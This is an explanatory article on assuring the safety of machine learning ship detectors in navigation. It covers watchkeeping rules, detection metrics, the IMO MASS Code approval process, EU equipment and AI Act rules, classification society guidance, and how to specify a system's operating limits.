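# Safety assurance of machine learning in ship navigation

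## How ships are navigated and where machine learning comes in

Safety assurance of machine learning in ship navigation means producing evidence that a navigation system with a learned component is safe enough for a stated use. In machine learning, an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples, instead of engineers writing them. In ship navigation, the examples are mostly photographs of other vessels, and the resulting software usually detects ships in camera images. Some of this software advises the officer on the bridge, and some sends data to systems that steer the ship. The existing rules for ships developed around human watchkeepers and around instruments such as radar, whose performance engineers can predict from physics.

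### Keeping a watch

At any time during a voyage, one officer, the officer of the watch, is in charge of the ship's navigation. Under the STCW Code, the international standard for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, this officer represents the master and is primarily responsible at all times for safe navigation and for obeying the COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's reprint of the Code's text, requires the officer to stay on the bridge until relieved, check course, position and speed at frequent intervals, and test the autopilot manually at least once a watch.

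Rule 5 of the COLREG requires every vessel to keep a lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", in the wording of the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*. The lookout must be able to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. "All available means" includes radar and, on its face, would also include a camera system, though as an addition to sight and hearing.

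The lookout is normally a person with no other duties. The STCW Code forbids giving the lookout any task that could interfere with keeping a lookout, and the person at the wheel does not count as the lookout except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the steering position. In daylight the officer on watch may be the sole lookout if weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers leave no doubt that this is safe, and if help can reach the bridge at once. After dark and in restricted visibility, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) wants a separate, dedicated lookout. The MCA's *Bridge navigational safety and risk of collision* (2025), which followed several accidents involving distracted or sleeping watchkeepers, treats alarms and electronic aids as support for the lookout and never as a replacement.

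Much of the lookout's work is watching bearings, the compass directions from one ship to another. If two ships holding their course and speed are going to collide, the bearing from each to the other stays the same as the distance shrinks. Under Rule 7, the officer must therefore presume a risk of collision if the bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. A very large ship, a tow, or any vessel at close range can be dangerous even while its bearing changes, and when in doubt the officer must assume that the risk exists. Rule 8 calls for action in ample time, with a change of course or speed large enough for the other ship to notice.

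### What the bridge equipment contributes

SOLAS, the safety convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping), specifies the equipment ships must carry. The table follows the Irish version, the Department of Transport's *Merchant Shipping (Solas V-Navigational Equipment) (No. 2) Rules 2024* (2024), which applies to ships built since July 2002. The table's thresholds are in gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume.

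| Equipment | What it supplies | Ships that must carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Range and bearing of other craft, buoys, shorelines and obstructions | 300 and over, and all passenger ships; a second radar from 3,000 |
| Plotting and tracking aids | Successive positions of radar targets, to determine collision risk | Electronic plotting from 300 and on all passenger ships; automatic tracking from 500; from 10,000, automatic plotting of at least 20 targets and simulation of a trial manoeuvre |
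| AIS (automatic identification system) | Identity, type, position, course and speed, as other ships broadcast them by radio | 300 and over on international voyages; other cargo ships from 500; all passenger ships |
| GNSS receiver (GPS or a similar satellite system) | The ship's own position, updated automatically | All ships |
| ECDIS (electronic chart display) | The chart on a screen, with the ship's position on it | On international voyages: passenger ships from 500, cargo ships and tankers from 3,000 |
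| Heading or track control (autopilot) | Automatic steering along a set heading or straight track | 10,000 and over |

Each of these has gaps. Radar works without the other ship's cooperation, but echoes from waves and rain can hide a small boat. Rule 6 of the COLREG lists, among the factors that govern a safe speed, the possibility that radar will not detect small vessels, ice and floating objects at an adequate range. AIS gives a ship's name and type, which radar cannot, but only for ships with a working transmitter, and the accuracy of the data depends on what the other ship sends. GNSS gives only the ship's own position. The chart shows where a buoy is supposed to be, not whether it has drifted.

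Camera makers market their products as a way to fill these gaps. To explain its partnership with the bridge-equipment maker Anschütz, announced in August in The Maritime Executive's *SEA.AI and Anschütz to Fuse Machine Vision into Autonomics* (2026), the machine-vision company SEA.AI describes a ferry crossing a crowded strait at night with an unlit fishing boat close to its path. Radar may not track the boat reliably, and the boat may carry no AIS. The example is a sales illustration, not a trial result, but radar and AIS do have these weaknesses.

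### Sense, understand, decide, act

An automated navigation system is often described as a chain of four steps, as in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory.

- **Sense:** cameras, radar, AIS, GNSS and motion sensors collect data.
- **Understand:** software finds and classifies objects in the images, then combines the results with the other sensors' data to place every obstacle, and the ship itself, in one picture. It also estimates where the moving objects are heading and so which water is free.
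- **Decide:** a path-search algorithm calculates the best track through that free water.
- **Act:** the control system turns the track into commands to the ship's steering and propulsion.

On a conventional bridge the officer and the lookout do most of the understanding and all of the deciding.

Adel and colleagues report that machine learning is used mainly in the second step, to detect and classify objects. In *VerifAI*, a study commissioned by the German maritime authority and finished in 2022, Koch, Stach and colleagues reviewed 18 products from 16 companies, from simple berthing aids to fully autonomous container ships. All 18 used colour cameras and recognised objects in the images. SEA.AI's software, on sale in 2026, uses optical and thermal cameras and labels what they pick up as a vessel, a buoy, debris or a person in the water.

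The role of machine learning in the third step is less clear. Path search does not need it, and in the planned SEA.AI and Anschütz combination the learned part identifies the fishing boat while Anschütz's navigation suite plans the way round it. But some of the products in the German review also predicted how other ships would behave, and some optimised routes. Koch and colleagues worked from product literature, so they could make only a first estimate of how much AI each product contained. An assessor therefore cannot assume that learning is limited to the camera, and has to ask the manufacturer which functions are learned.

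### Systems that advise and systems that steer

An autopilot already steers large ships, but a person chooses the heading. Safety depends on whether the software only informs that choice or makes it.

The Indian manufacturer Accurate Industrial Controls sells both advisory and fully autonomous systems. Its advisory system, Drishtipatha, launched on 2 December and is described in The Maritime Executive's *Accurate Launches 'Wheelhouse Co-Navigator' to Test Autonomy from Bridge* (2026). It works mainly from radar, with cameras as an option. It assesses collision risk, sounds an alarm, shows red, amber or green, and suggests an avoiding manoeuvre that the company says complies with the COLREG. The crew keeps control of steering and propulsion. Drishtipatha uses detection technology from the company's ISACA platform, which runs fully autonomous boats, and the Indian Navy has ordered the conversion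 of six patrol boats into unmanned craft.

If this shared technology overlooks a fishing boat, the lookout on a workboat with Drishtipatha may still spot it. An unmanned boat will steer as if the fishing boat were not there, unless another sensor or a remote supervisor catches the error. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in one product and unacceptable in the other. The Anschütz suite falls between the two because it is intended to propose a course change for the officer to confirm. The protection this gives depends on whether the officer really checks the proposal.

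### How a detector learns, and why its data sheet tells less than a radar's

A ship detector is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers start by collecting images. People then label each vessel by drawing a box around it and recording its type. During training, an algorithm passes an image through the network, compares the boxes the network produces with the labelled ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. In the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, one design that Adel and colleagues describe, a 16-layer network processes the image first. Further layers then shift and stretch preset boxes to fit the objects and give each box a confidence score. The manufacturer sets the threshold score above which the system reports a ship. Lowering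 the threshold detects more ships but also causes more false alarms.

After training, the manufacturer can freeze the model so that its parameters no longer change and the same image always produces the same answer. Koch and colleagues consider only frozen models, because a model that kept learning could stop behaving as it did when it was tested.

The image datasets strongly reflect where they were collected. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar, 2024) covers 38 datasets made for uncrewed surface vessels. SeaShips, for instance, has 31,455 images from harbours in China, with six classes of object, while ABOShips has 9,880 from the sea off Finland, with nine. A detector trained on one may do worse on the other, a problem called domain shift. Adel and colleagues give the more extreme example of images from the Antarctic and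 from warm water, which would differ in vessel types, light and image quality.

For comparison, IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) requires an X-band (9 GHz) radar to detect a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3.4 nautical miles. The boat must appear in at least 8 of 10 scans, with the antenna 15 metres above the sea and a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000. A ship making 20 knots covers that distance in about ten minutes, so an officer can use the standard to estimate how much warning to expect. This calculation is possible because, for radar purposes, the boat can be described by its height (2 metres) and reflecting area (2.5 square metres). A laboratory can check the result using the test methods in IEC 62388, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013).

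The radar figures are not guaranteed either, because they apply to clear conditions and the actual range varies with the atmosphere and with the target's material and angle. But the shortfall depends on variables that engineers know how to measure, and IMO requires the user manual to state how much performance is lost in light and heavy rain, in sea states 2 and 5, and in combinations of these.

Nothing comparable exists for a learned detector. Adel and colleagues point out that the network could in principle be written out as equations, but these would have no straightforward physical meaning. Whether the detector finds a given boat depends on how closely the picture resembles the training images in features such as background, light and angle, and nobody has a scale for measuring that resemblance. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change the result. Koch and colleagues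 also found no IMO performance requirement for colour or infrared cameras, although every product they reviewed relied on a colour camera. A data sheet's claim that a system will recognise 95% of ships is therefore only as good as the images behind it. The way to check the claim is to run the frozen model on pictures whose correct answers, known as the ground truth, are already established, and count how many ships it recognises.

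### Misses, false alarms and recall

Koch and colleagues explain the counting using made-up numbers for a hypothetical camera that recognises ships and reports their bearings. Their example has 1,250 cases.

| | System reports a ship | System reports no ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ship present | 980 | 4 |
| No ship present | 1 | 265 |

The system missed four ships by not reporting them, and it raised one false alarm, or false positive, by reporting a ship that wasn't there. Recall is the share of real ships that the system finds, 980 out of 984, or 99.6%. The miss rate is the share it doesn't find, 4 out of 984, or 0.4%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases with no ship present in which the system reports one, 1 out of 266, or just under 0.4%.

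Both percentages need careful interpretation, even though they look excellent. If the four missed ships were all small boats, and the test contained only ten small boats, the system would have missed 40% of them with the same overall recall. The false-positive rate depends on what counts as a case. The invented camera takes 15 images a second, or 54,000 an hour. If each image of empty sea were a separate case, one false alarm in 266 would mean about 200 an hour, and no crew would leave such a system switched on. But successive images are nearly identical, so errors come in runs, and the crew could hear far fewer alarms than that, though the table doesn't show how many.

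### Assurance, and the two things that can receive approval

Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use must be stated because a detector may deserve confidence for cargo ships in daylight but none for fishing boats at night.

Specialists disagree about whether the evidence must include an explanation of how a model works. Koch and colleagues argue that a regulator needs to know whether a model's answers are right, while how it reaches them is of interest to the manufacturer. They would treat the model as a black box and test its outputs against its inputs, without requiring an explanation. This suits an authority that must assess many designs whose makers want to keep them secret. Adel and colleagues think it is no longer acceptable to trust a black box for its high accuracy alone, and they count explanation among the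 foundations of trust. One of their tools is the salience map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Such a map could show, for example, that a detector was responding to a ship's wake, a fault that a test would reveal only if it included stationary ships. Output testing seems unavoidable in either case because an explanation does not provide an error rate, and explanations seem most useful for deciding what to test next.

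Navigation equipment and ships are approved separately. Type approval certifies an equipment design, so that every unit built to it can be installed on ships. Ireland's Department of Transport requires type approval for all the navigation equipment that its rules prescribe. In the EU, an accredited body examines the technical design and a sample, and a further check confirms that series-produced units match the approved type. Ship approval covers one vessel with its installed equipment, crew and intended operation. The flag state's government grants it, or a classification society, which is a technical survey organisation, does so on the government's behalf. A detector could pass the equipment test and still be useless on a ship where a crane blocks the camera's view. In May 2026 the IMO adopted a separate safety code, the MASS Code, for ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions,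 but it is not yet mandatory.

Buyers can easily mistake approval of one product for approval of a related one. The Indian Register of Shipping, a classification society, issued a statement of compliance for the ISACA software after sea trials in 2026. Drishtipatha uses the same technology base, but its maker describes it in The Maritime Executive as a distinct product, so the ISACA statement does not by itself approve Drishtipatha.

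An assessor has four questions to settle, whether the system is a single camera or a whole ship. The first is whether the training and test images cover the vessels, light and weather that the system will meet. The second is how accurate the system must be, since a missed detection can do much more harm on an unmanned boat than when the system only assists a human lookout. The third is whether anyone can interfere with the system through the radio signals that GNSS and AIS depend on, the ship's network or the image itself. The fourth is what the human can still do when the system is wrong or stops, and how many minutes they have to do it.

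## Which rules apply and who gives approval

The route to approval depends on the ship and on how the software's output is used. The hypothetical camera in the study by Koch and colleagues shows each ship's bearing over the live picture on a bridge screen. It also sends the bearings as a data stream in NMEA 0183, a common format for messages between navigation instruments. As long as an officer reads the screen and decides what to do, the camera is an advisory system. If the data stream feeds software that alters course, the camera becomes part of an autonomous function and comes under different rules, even though its code is unchanged. A different set of rules applies on a small survey boat with no crew.

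In the table, "the Administration" means the flag state's government, and a "notified body" means a test organisation that an EU country has accredited.

| Product | Main rules | Who approves | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory system on a crewed ship | Marine-equipment rules, if they cover the product; SOLAS and the COLREG apply to the ship as before | In the EU, a notified body or a national authority | Whether the Administration agrees that the system only advises |
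| Autonomous function on a cargo ship | The MASS Code, in addition to SOLAS and the COLREG | The Administration, or a classification society acting for it | Whether the Administration finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for the ship |
| Small uncrewed craft | National rules, with the MASS Code as far as practicable | The flag state's maritime authority | Which national code covers the craft, and whose waters it will work in |

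### What kind of rule the MASS Code is

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), printed in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The resolution invites governments to give effect to the Code from 1 July 2026 but does not oblige them to. The Code's provisions use "should" where SOLAS uses "shall", and a flag state may adopt the whole Code, borrow parts of it or keep its own procedure. A government that writes the Code into national law makes it binding on its own ships.

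According to IMO's announcement (2026), autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS and the other mandatory instruments. If an owner uses the Code to meet a SOLAS requirement in some other way, the Administration should record the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificate.

The Code covers a ship that meets three conditions. It must be a cargo ship under chapter I of SOLAS, which in practice means at least 500 gross tonnage and international voyages. It must have systems that allow autonomous or remote operation. The Administration must also consider compliance with the other rules impracticable or insufficient. Passenger ships fail the first condition, so the Code does not cover the ferry in SEA.AI's sales example. The Code also excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. Two flag states could judge the third condition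 differently for the same ship, so an owner would do well to get the answer in writing before ordering equipment.

The Code applies to individual functions, even on a ship whose crew handles the rest. It is less clear whether an advisory system brings a ship under the Code. According to the preamble, enhanced automation does not make a ship a MASS, but autonomous or remotely operated technology does if it augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform. A system such as Drishtipatha, which suggests a manoeuvre and leaves the steering to the crew, looks like enhanced automation. However, "autonomous" is defined broadly. It describes equipment that determines control actions without human intervention, and "control action" includes acquiring and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. A camera that finds ships by itself arguably acquires and analyses information.

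The narrower reading is more sensible, because the wide reading would class much of the merchant fleet as autonomous ships just for having radar with automatic tracking. But the text does not exclude the wide reading, so the manufacturer of an advisory system should describe exactly where its output goes and ask the Administration to confirm that the Code does not apply. That confirmation no longer holds if someone later connects the data stream to the autopilot.

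For ships below 500 gross tonnage, the resolution invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable. It does not specify which provisions are practicable on a boat that may have no cabin, so national law has to do so. For example, the third edition of the UK's Workboat Code, which covers commercial craft under 24 metres, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. The COLREG apply at sea to craft of any size, so small boats must also keep a lookout.

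### Five steps to a certificate

The applicant for a MASS certificate, whom the Code calls the Submitter, will usually be the owner or the shipyard. The Code sets out five steps and lists the documents for each.

1. **Preliminary design development.** The Submitter writes the concept of operations (ConOps), which describes what the ship will do, where, and with which people and systems. A high-level risk assessment identifies the functions where a failure would be most dangerous. The Submitter also drafts the approval basis, the document that sets out the requirements the ship will have to meet, and a register of actions still to be done.
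2. **Preliminary design approval.** A full risk assessment follows, with a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. A regulatory gap analysis lists every departure from the existing rules and justifies it. The Submitter also presents a verification and validation plan, which says how tests will show that each function works. The plan has to cover incorrect and unexpected inputs as well as ordinary ones.
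3. **Testing, simulation and other verification.** The Submitter sends in each test procedure beforehand and each report afterwards. The Code recommends model tests or simulation before the full-scale test, but they should not replace it.
4. **Final approval.** The Submitter links each test report to the item of the plan that it answers, summarises why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, and proposes what surveyors should inspect in future.
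5. **Operation.** The Administration may attach conditions. If a later change alters the ConOps, the Submitter repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

The steps may overlap, and the level of detail should rise with the ship's complexity, novelty and risk. The Administration can also accept a different process.

A ship that gains approval receives a MASS Safety Certificate with a record attached. If people ashore operate any of its functions, the remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it serves. A ship can begin operating during step 3 on a provisional certificate, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the Administration has accepted any simulation results. This certificate limits the ship to a stated period and area.

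IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that, before the adoption, delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these provisional certificates. Under the adopted text, the Administration (the flag state) issues them. However, one state reiterated in the same debate its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its jurisdiction, so an owner planning trials abroad also has to ask the coastal state.

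These steps apply to the ship as a whole, and individual systems enter the process through the verification and validation plan. The maker of a detector therefore supplies evidence to the Submitter instead of going through the steps itself. If the maker finishes testing before the plan exists, the evidence may not meet the plan's requirements. For example, a report on 5,000 daylight images is little use if the plan later requires images taken at dusk and in spray. The maker and the Submitter should agree on the detector's part of the plan during step 2, while the maker can still collect more images.

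### Why the applicant has to propose the numbers

The Code's basic test is a level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship", but it gives no figure for that level. The working group that finished the text describes parts I and II as prescriptive and part III, which includes the navigation chapter, as goal-based. In a goal-based rule, the regulator states the required result and the applicant chooses how to achieve it. Each chapter of part III has a goal, followed by functional requirements and, in many cases, "expected performances" that spell out those requirements.

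The navigation chapter shows how general these are. Its goal is to provide for safe navigation. One functional requirement is that the navigation system maintain adequate situational awareness. To meet it, the system is expected to continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation, analyse the current situation and predict how it will develop, and make the results accessible. Action to avoid a collision must be timely and within safe operating limits. The chapter does not specify how many ships the system may overlook, at what distance or in what light.

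The software chapter is no more specific. Software should behave consistently, stably and resiliently in a variety of circumstances, and its developers should prevent unintended bias. The bias principle could matter for a detector that finds container ships more reliably than wooden fishing boats, but the chapter doesn't set how large a difference is permissible. One of the few specific figures in the Code is a minimum of 30 days for storing logged data. The model ConOps gives an example traffic limit of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, without a value for X.

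The Submitter fills in such blanks by drawing evaluation criteria from the Code's principles and goals and from the risk assessment. The Submitter must agree these criteria, and the plan for assessing them, with the Administration. This should happen by the end of step 2, when the design should be clear enough to set performance criteria that tests can verify. The owner of a ship with the hypothetical camera might propose the figure on the camera's data sheet, recognition of 95% of ships. At that rate, if the ship meets 40 others in a day, the camera would miss two of them on average. The Administration would want to know whether radar or a person would detect those two, and might demand a higher figure if neither would.

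The Applicant and the Administration may also understand the conventional-ship test differently. The Code allows a risk assessment of the ship as a whole, of single functions, or both. A camera that detects less than a good lookout could fail an assessment of the lookout function alone but pass one of the whole ship, because the software never falls asleep and the radar detects some of what the camera misses. Since the Code does not specify which assessment to use, the parties should state in the approval basis which comparison they are making.

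There is a reasonable case for leaving the numbers open. No single miss rate would suit both a berthing aid and an autonomous container ship. One of the Code's stated objectives is to avoid unintended barriers to new technology. Some delegations stressed this again at the May session because the technology and experience with it are still developing. Mistakes in a binding rule also take a long time to correct. For example, the SOLAS amendments that the Committee adopted in May 2026 do not enter into force until January 2028.

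However, the arrangement depends on an Administration that can judge whether the proposed accuracy figures are adequate. The Committee heard that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships. An applicant with a weak detector could look for a flag state that applies little scrutiny. Other states would not easily notice, because the record attached to the certificate has fields for operating limits, fallback states and departures from the rules, but none for agreed accuracy criteria. A ship that changes flag loses its certificate, and the new Administration must be fully satisfied before issuing another, so the owner may have to negotiate the accuracy figures again.

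The objection is strongest for detection. IMO's radar standard sets a detection range without prescribing the radar's design, so a numerical limit can leave designers free to choose how to meet it. For a camera, though, a rule such as "at least 98% of fishing boats" would be meaningless if each applicant could choose the test images. Common limits would need a common set of images, or at least common rules for assembling one, and the Code provides neither. Until one of these exists, case-by-case agreement is defensible, but Administrations should publish what they agree.

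### The road to a mandatory code

IMO plans to replace the voluntary Code with a mandatory one under a new chapter XVI of SOLAS. Before then, governments and industry will report how the voluntary Code works in practice, as part of an experience-building phase.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee's 112th session works on a framework for the experience-building phase |
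| 2028 | Drafting of the mandatory code begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

As of 5 December 2026, the Committee had taken no decisions that month because its session had not begun. The session runs from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The Committee was supposed to start on the framework at its May session but ran out of time. The working group's draft tasks for December include the framework, a reporting template, specifications for a data repository, and detailed requests to the other IMO bodies that will review the Code.

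The template may be the most important of these for machine learning. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wants standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Reports of missed detections and false alarms, with the conditions in which they occurred, would give the drafters of the mandatory code a basis for numerical limits. If the form covers only whether users found the Code workable, the drafters will be no better able to set those limits than they were in 2026.

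The 2032 date could well slip. Several delegations called it unrealistic in May and suggested 2036, and the working group described it as ambitious. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), from the classification society DNV, gives 2032 as the earliest date and adds that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. When Koch and colleagues wrote in 2022, IMO's road map still had an international framework arriving in 2028. A ship ordered now will probably spend several years under the voluntary Code and most of its working life under a mandatory one that nobody has written yet. The owner should keep the test evidence as well as the certificate, since a later authority may want to judge that evidence against different criteria.

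### Equipment approval in the European Union

An advisory camera on a crewed ship needs a different kind of approval, if it needs one at all. On EU-flagged ships, the EU's Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment that the flag state has to approve under the international conventions. The Directive offers several procedures, called modules. For series production, module B is an examination of the design and a sample, and the manufacturer then chooses module D, E or F for checking the units. Module D is a check on quality assurance throughout production, module E is a check on quality assurance for the finished product, and in module F the notified body checks every unit or a statistical sample. Module G is for equipment built singly or in small numbers.

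All these modules check a product against a standard. An implementing regulation sorts equipment into nine categories, such as life-saving appliances and navigation equipment, and lists the requirements and test standards for each. The ninth category is for equipment without a complete set of standards. Koch and colleagues found no category or test procedure for AI-based systems in the version then in force, and concluded that none of the modules could be used to certify such a system.

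They explain only briefly why the modules fail. Modules D, E and F mainly check whether later units match the first, which is easy with a frozen model because every copy of the software is identical. It is harder to establish whether the design works on ships and in weather that its makers never photographed, and module B can cover this only if a standard specifies how to examine it.

The study therefore proposes an additional module K for AI, which is not part of the Directive. Koch and colleagues wrote its text as an audit guideline for the German maritime authority, the BSH. The audit follows a fixed order.

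- **Before the audit,** the manufacturer divides the system into parts that the authority can test separately, specifies the conditions in which each must work, and describes the data behind each. For the hypothetical camera, one such part is the recognition of ships in the image.
- **The preliminary audit** establishes whether the product is an AI-based system of the kind that needs this procedure, and whether anyone can test it at all.
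- **The main audit** is the test itself. The authority and the manufacturer first consult, in several rounds if necessary, on obtaining suitable test data.
- **The re-audit** returns to the system later, since the world in which a frozen model works can change even though the model does not.

The authority takes the steps in sequence. A system that fails one goes back to the manufacturer for rework.

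Whether the EU needs a new module for this is debatable. If IMO or a standards body published a performance standard for ship-detecting cameras, with a test method, module B could probably apply it much as it applies the radar standard. Module K has the advantage of not having to wait for such a standard, because it takes the criteria from the manufacturer's own specification. But this has the same weakness as the MASS Code, since a manufacturer can reduce what it has to prove by promising less.

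Until one or the other exists, a manufacturer in Germany can ask about national certification, which is available for equipment that German law requires to be certified but that has no internationally harmonised requirements. Other EU countries must recognise the certificate if the level of safety satisfies their own rules. If no law requires a product to be certified, its maker can sell it without certification but may want a classification society's statement to reassure buyers.

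### How the EU AI Act treats marine equipment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that serve as safety components of regulated products. Koch and colleagues, working from the 2021 draft, expected the Act to classify marine equipment as high-risk and require an assessment of the maker's quality management and technical documentation.

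The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the Marine Equipment Directive in section B of Annex I, together with the laws on aircraft, cars and trains. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply directly to products under these laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical specifications and test standards for marine equipment. A manufacturer would thus meet these requirements as part of marine-equipment approval rather than in a separate AI assessment.

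The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators wanted the new deadlines in place before 2 August, when the high-risk duties were due to take effect.

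None of this appears to change the legal position of marine equipment. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) lists three laws that the regulation amends: the AI Act, the aviation safety regulation and the machinery regulation. The Marine Equipment Directive is not among them. Machinery is now largely outside the AI Act, and the Commission will issue safety rules for AI in machines later. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the Commission may also reduce the Act's requirements for other regulated products. A manufacturer should check the consolidated text of Article 2 and Annex I before relying on the 2024 arrangement, and should watch for new marine-equipment specifications, where AI requirements would appear.

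An advisory camera may fall outside both the Marine Equipment Directive and the AI Act. If no convention requires a flag state to approve the camera, the directive does not cover it. The AI Act's rule for safety components of regulated products then does not apply either, because there is no regulated product.

### What classification societies add

A classification society can be involved in two ways. Under the MASS Code, the flag state's Administration may let a society issue the certificates as a recognised organisation, and the society then applies the flag state's criteria. A society also has its own rules, which the owner agrees by contract to follow to keep the ship in class. A certificate issued under the society's own rules does not commit the flag state, so buyers and manufacturers need to know in which role the society issued a document.

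The societies' documents also differ in how binding they are. DNV's rules include the AROS notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. A notation is an optional entry in the ship's class record, but an owner who wants one must meet its requirements. DNV's class guideline CG-0264 explains how the society assesses such ships, beginning with a concept of operations and a risk analysis. Its recommended practice RP-0671 is voluntary and covers AI-enabled systems in any industry. Of the three, it addresses the machine learning component most directly.

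The American Bureau of Shipping also grants notations for autonomous and remote-control functions and expects a ConOps and a risk assessment. Lloyd's Register published a goal-based code for unmanned marine systems in 2017. Its scope makes it more useful for small uncrewed craft, to which the MASS Code applies only as far as practicable.

Bureau Veritas issued NI692 in October 2025. The society uses NR for rules and NI for guidance notes, so NI692 binds an applicant only if a contract, a rule or an Administration refers to it. The note predates the adopted MASS Code by seven months, so any reference it makes to the Code is to a draft.

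A ConOps and a risk assessment are common to the DNV and American Bureau of Shipping documents and the Code, so an applicant can prepare them once for both the classification society and the flag state. The applicant should get the society to confirm in writing which edition of its document it will apply, and ask whether that edition sets an accuracy figure for detection or leaves it to be agreed. If the figure is left open, the flag state and the society should agree on one figure before testing starts.

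## Defining the function, its operating limits and its hazards

The flag state and the classification society need to know what the system is for before they can agree on an accuracy figure. A figure of 95% could refer to container ships at noon or to fishing boats at dusk. The applicant therefore describes the ship's work, divides the system into testable parts, and states the conditions in which each part works. This has to come before the search for hazards, which needs a definite system to examine.

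### Writing the concept of operations

The ConOps must be detailed enough for others to assess the risks. The template in IMO's MASS Code has sections on the autonomous functions, the ship's dimensions and manoeuvrability, operating limits, contingency plans, any remote operations centre, tasks left to people, and applicable rules. The owner should re-evaluate the document after any change in hardware, software, operation or management.

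The maker of a detector will mainly need the part of *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) that breaks a ship's mission into phases, operations, control functions and single control actions. If the mission is to carry cargo between two ports, arrival in port is a phase, docking is an operation, manoeuvring is a control function and adjusting the speed is a control action. The breakdown matters because the harm a fault does depends on where the ship is. A camera that misses small boats is a minor problem in mid-ocean but a serious one off a fishing harbour.

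A hypothetical cargo ship, 200 metres long and 30 metres wide, sails along a coast with nobody on board while a master and remote operators supervise it from shore. "The ship navigates autonomously in coastal waters" would be too vague to test as its concept of operations (ConOps). A better ConOps would state that, between the two harbour entrances, the navigation system keeps the lookout by radar, AIS and camera at speeds up to 14 knots, and that each operator supervises one ship. It would also have to state what replaces the camera after dark, because the camera works only in daylight and the ship can't simply stop at sunset.

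### Dividing the sensor into modules

The camera is the hypothetical product in the study by Koch and colleagues. It is mounted on the foremast, faces straight ahead and takes 15 colour images a second, each 2592 by 1944 pixels, with a 122-degree field of view.

Koch and colleagues call the separately testable parts of a system modules. A tester must be able to match each module's outputs to the inputs that produced them. The study splits the sensor in two:

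- **The ship-recognition module** receives the images. It returns each image with a list of boxes, one around every ship it has found.
- **The bearing module** receives the images and the boxes. It converts each box into a bearing in degrees, draws the bearings over the picture on a screen, and sends them to other equipment as a data stream.

The manufacturer supplies both modules in a form that the authority can run. The authority can then check the bearing module's geometry independently of the recognition module, using boxes that a person has drawn correctly. If recognition is poor, the manufacturer can retrain the recognition module without rewriting the bearing module.

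### Stating the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a particular system or function is designed to work. Koch and colleagues want an ODD for each module, with a fixed range for every input and a rule for what the module does with values outside that range. The bearing module inherits the limits of the recognition module because it needs the bounding boxes that the recognition module produces. Koch and colleagues use "operating envelope" for the range of values that a single module accepts, which can mislead readers familiar with the MASS Code, where "operational envelope" applies to the whole ship.

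The data sheet gives part of the recognition module's ODD but omits target size, range and sea state. The right-hand column of the table uses illustrative values to show how a manufacturer might complete the ODD.

| Condition | On the data sheet | A possible complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Clear, with no precipitation, fog, spray or dust | At least 5 nautical miles, with none of these between camera and target |
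| Light | Daylight | Sun above the horizon, including low sun in the picture |
| Sea state | None, but roll up to 5° and pitch up to 3° | The same roll and pitch, and waves up to 2.5 metres |
| Target size | None, but cargo ships only | Cargo ships that span at least 10 pixels |
| Range | None | For a ship of 200 by 30 metres, 0.2 to 5 miles side-on and 0.2 to 1.1 miles end-on |
| Camera mounting | On the foremast, facing dead ahead, nothing obscuring the lens | The same, 20 metres above the water, aimed to within 0.5°, with a clean lens |

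Target size and range should be specified together because they jointly determine how many pixels a target covers in the image, which is all the software has to work with. Suppose the 122 degrees are the width of the view and the lens is an ordinary one that keeps straight lines straight. The centre of the picture then has about 12.5 pixels per degree. At 3.4 nautical miles, the distance at which IMO's standard requires a radar to detect a 10-metre boat, a 200-metre ship spans about 23 pixels side-on and three end-on, and the 10-metre boat spans one.

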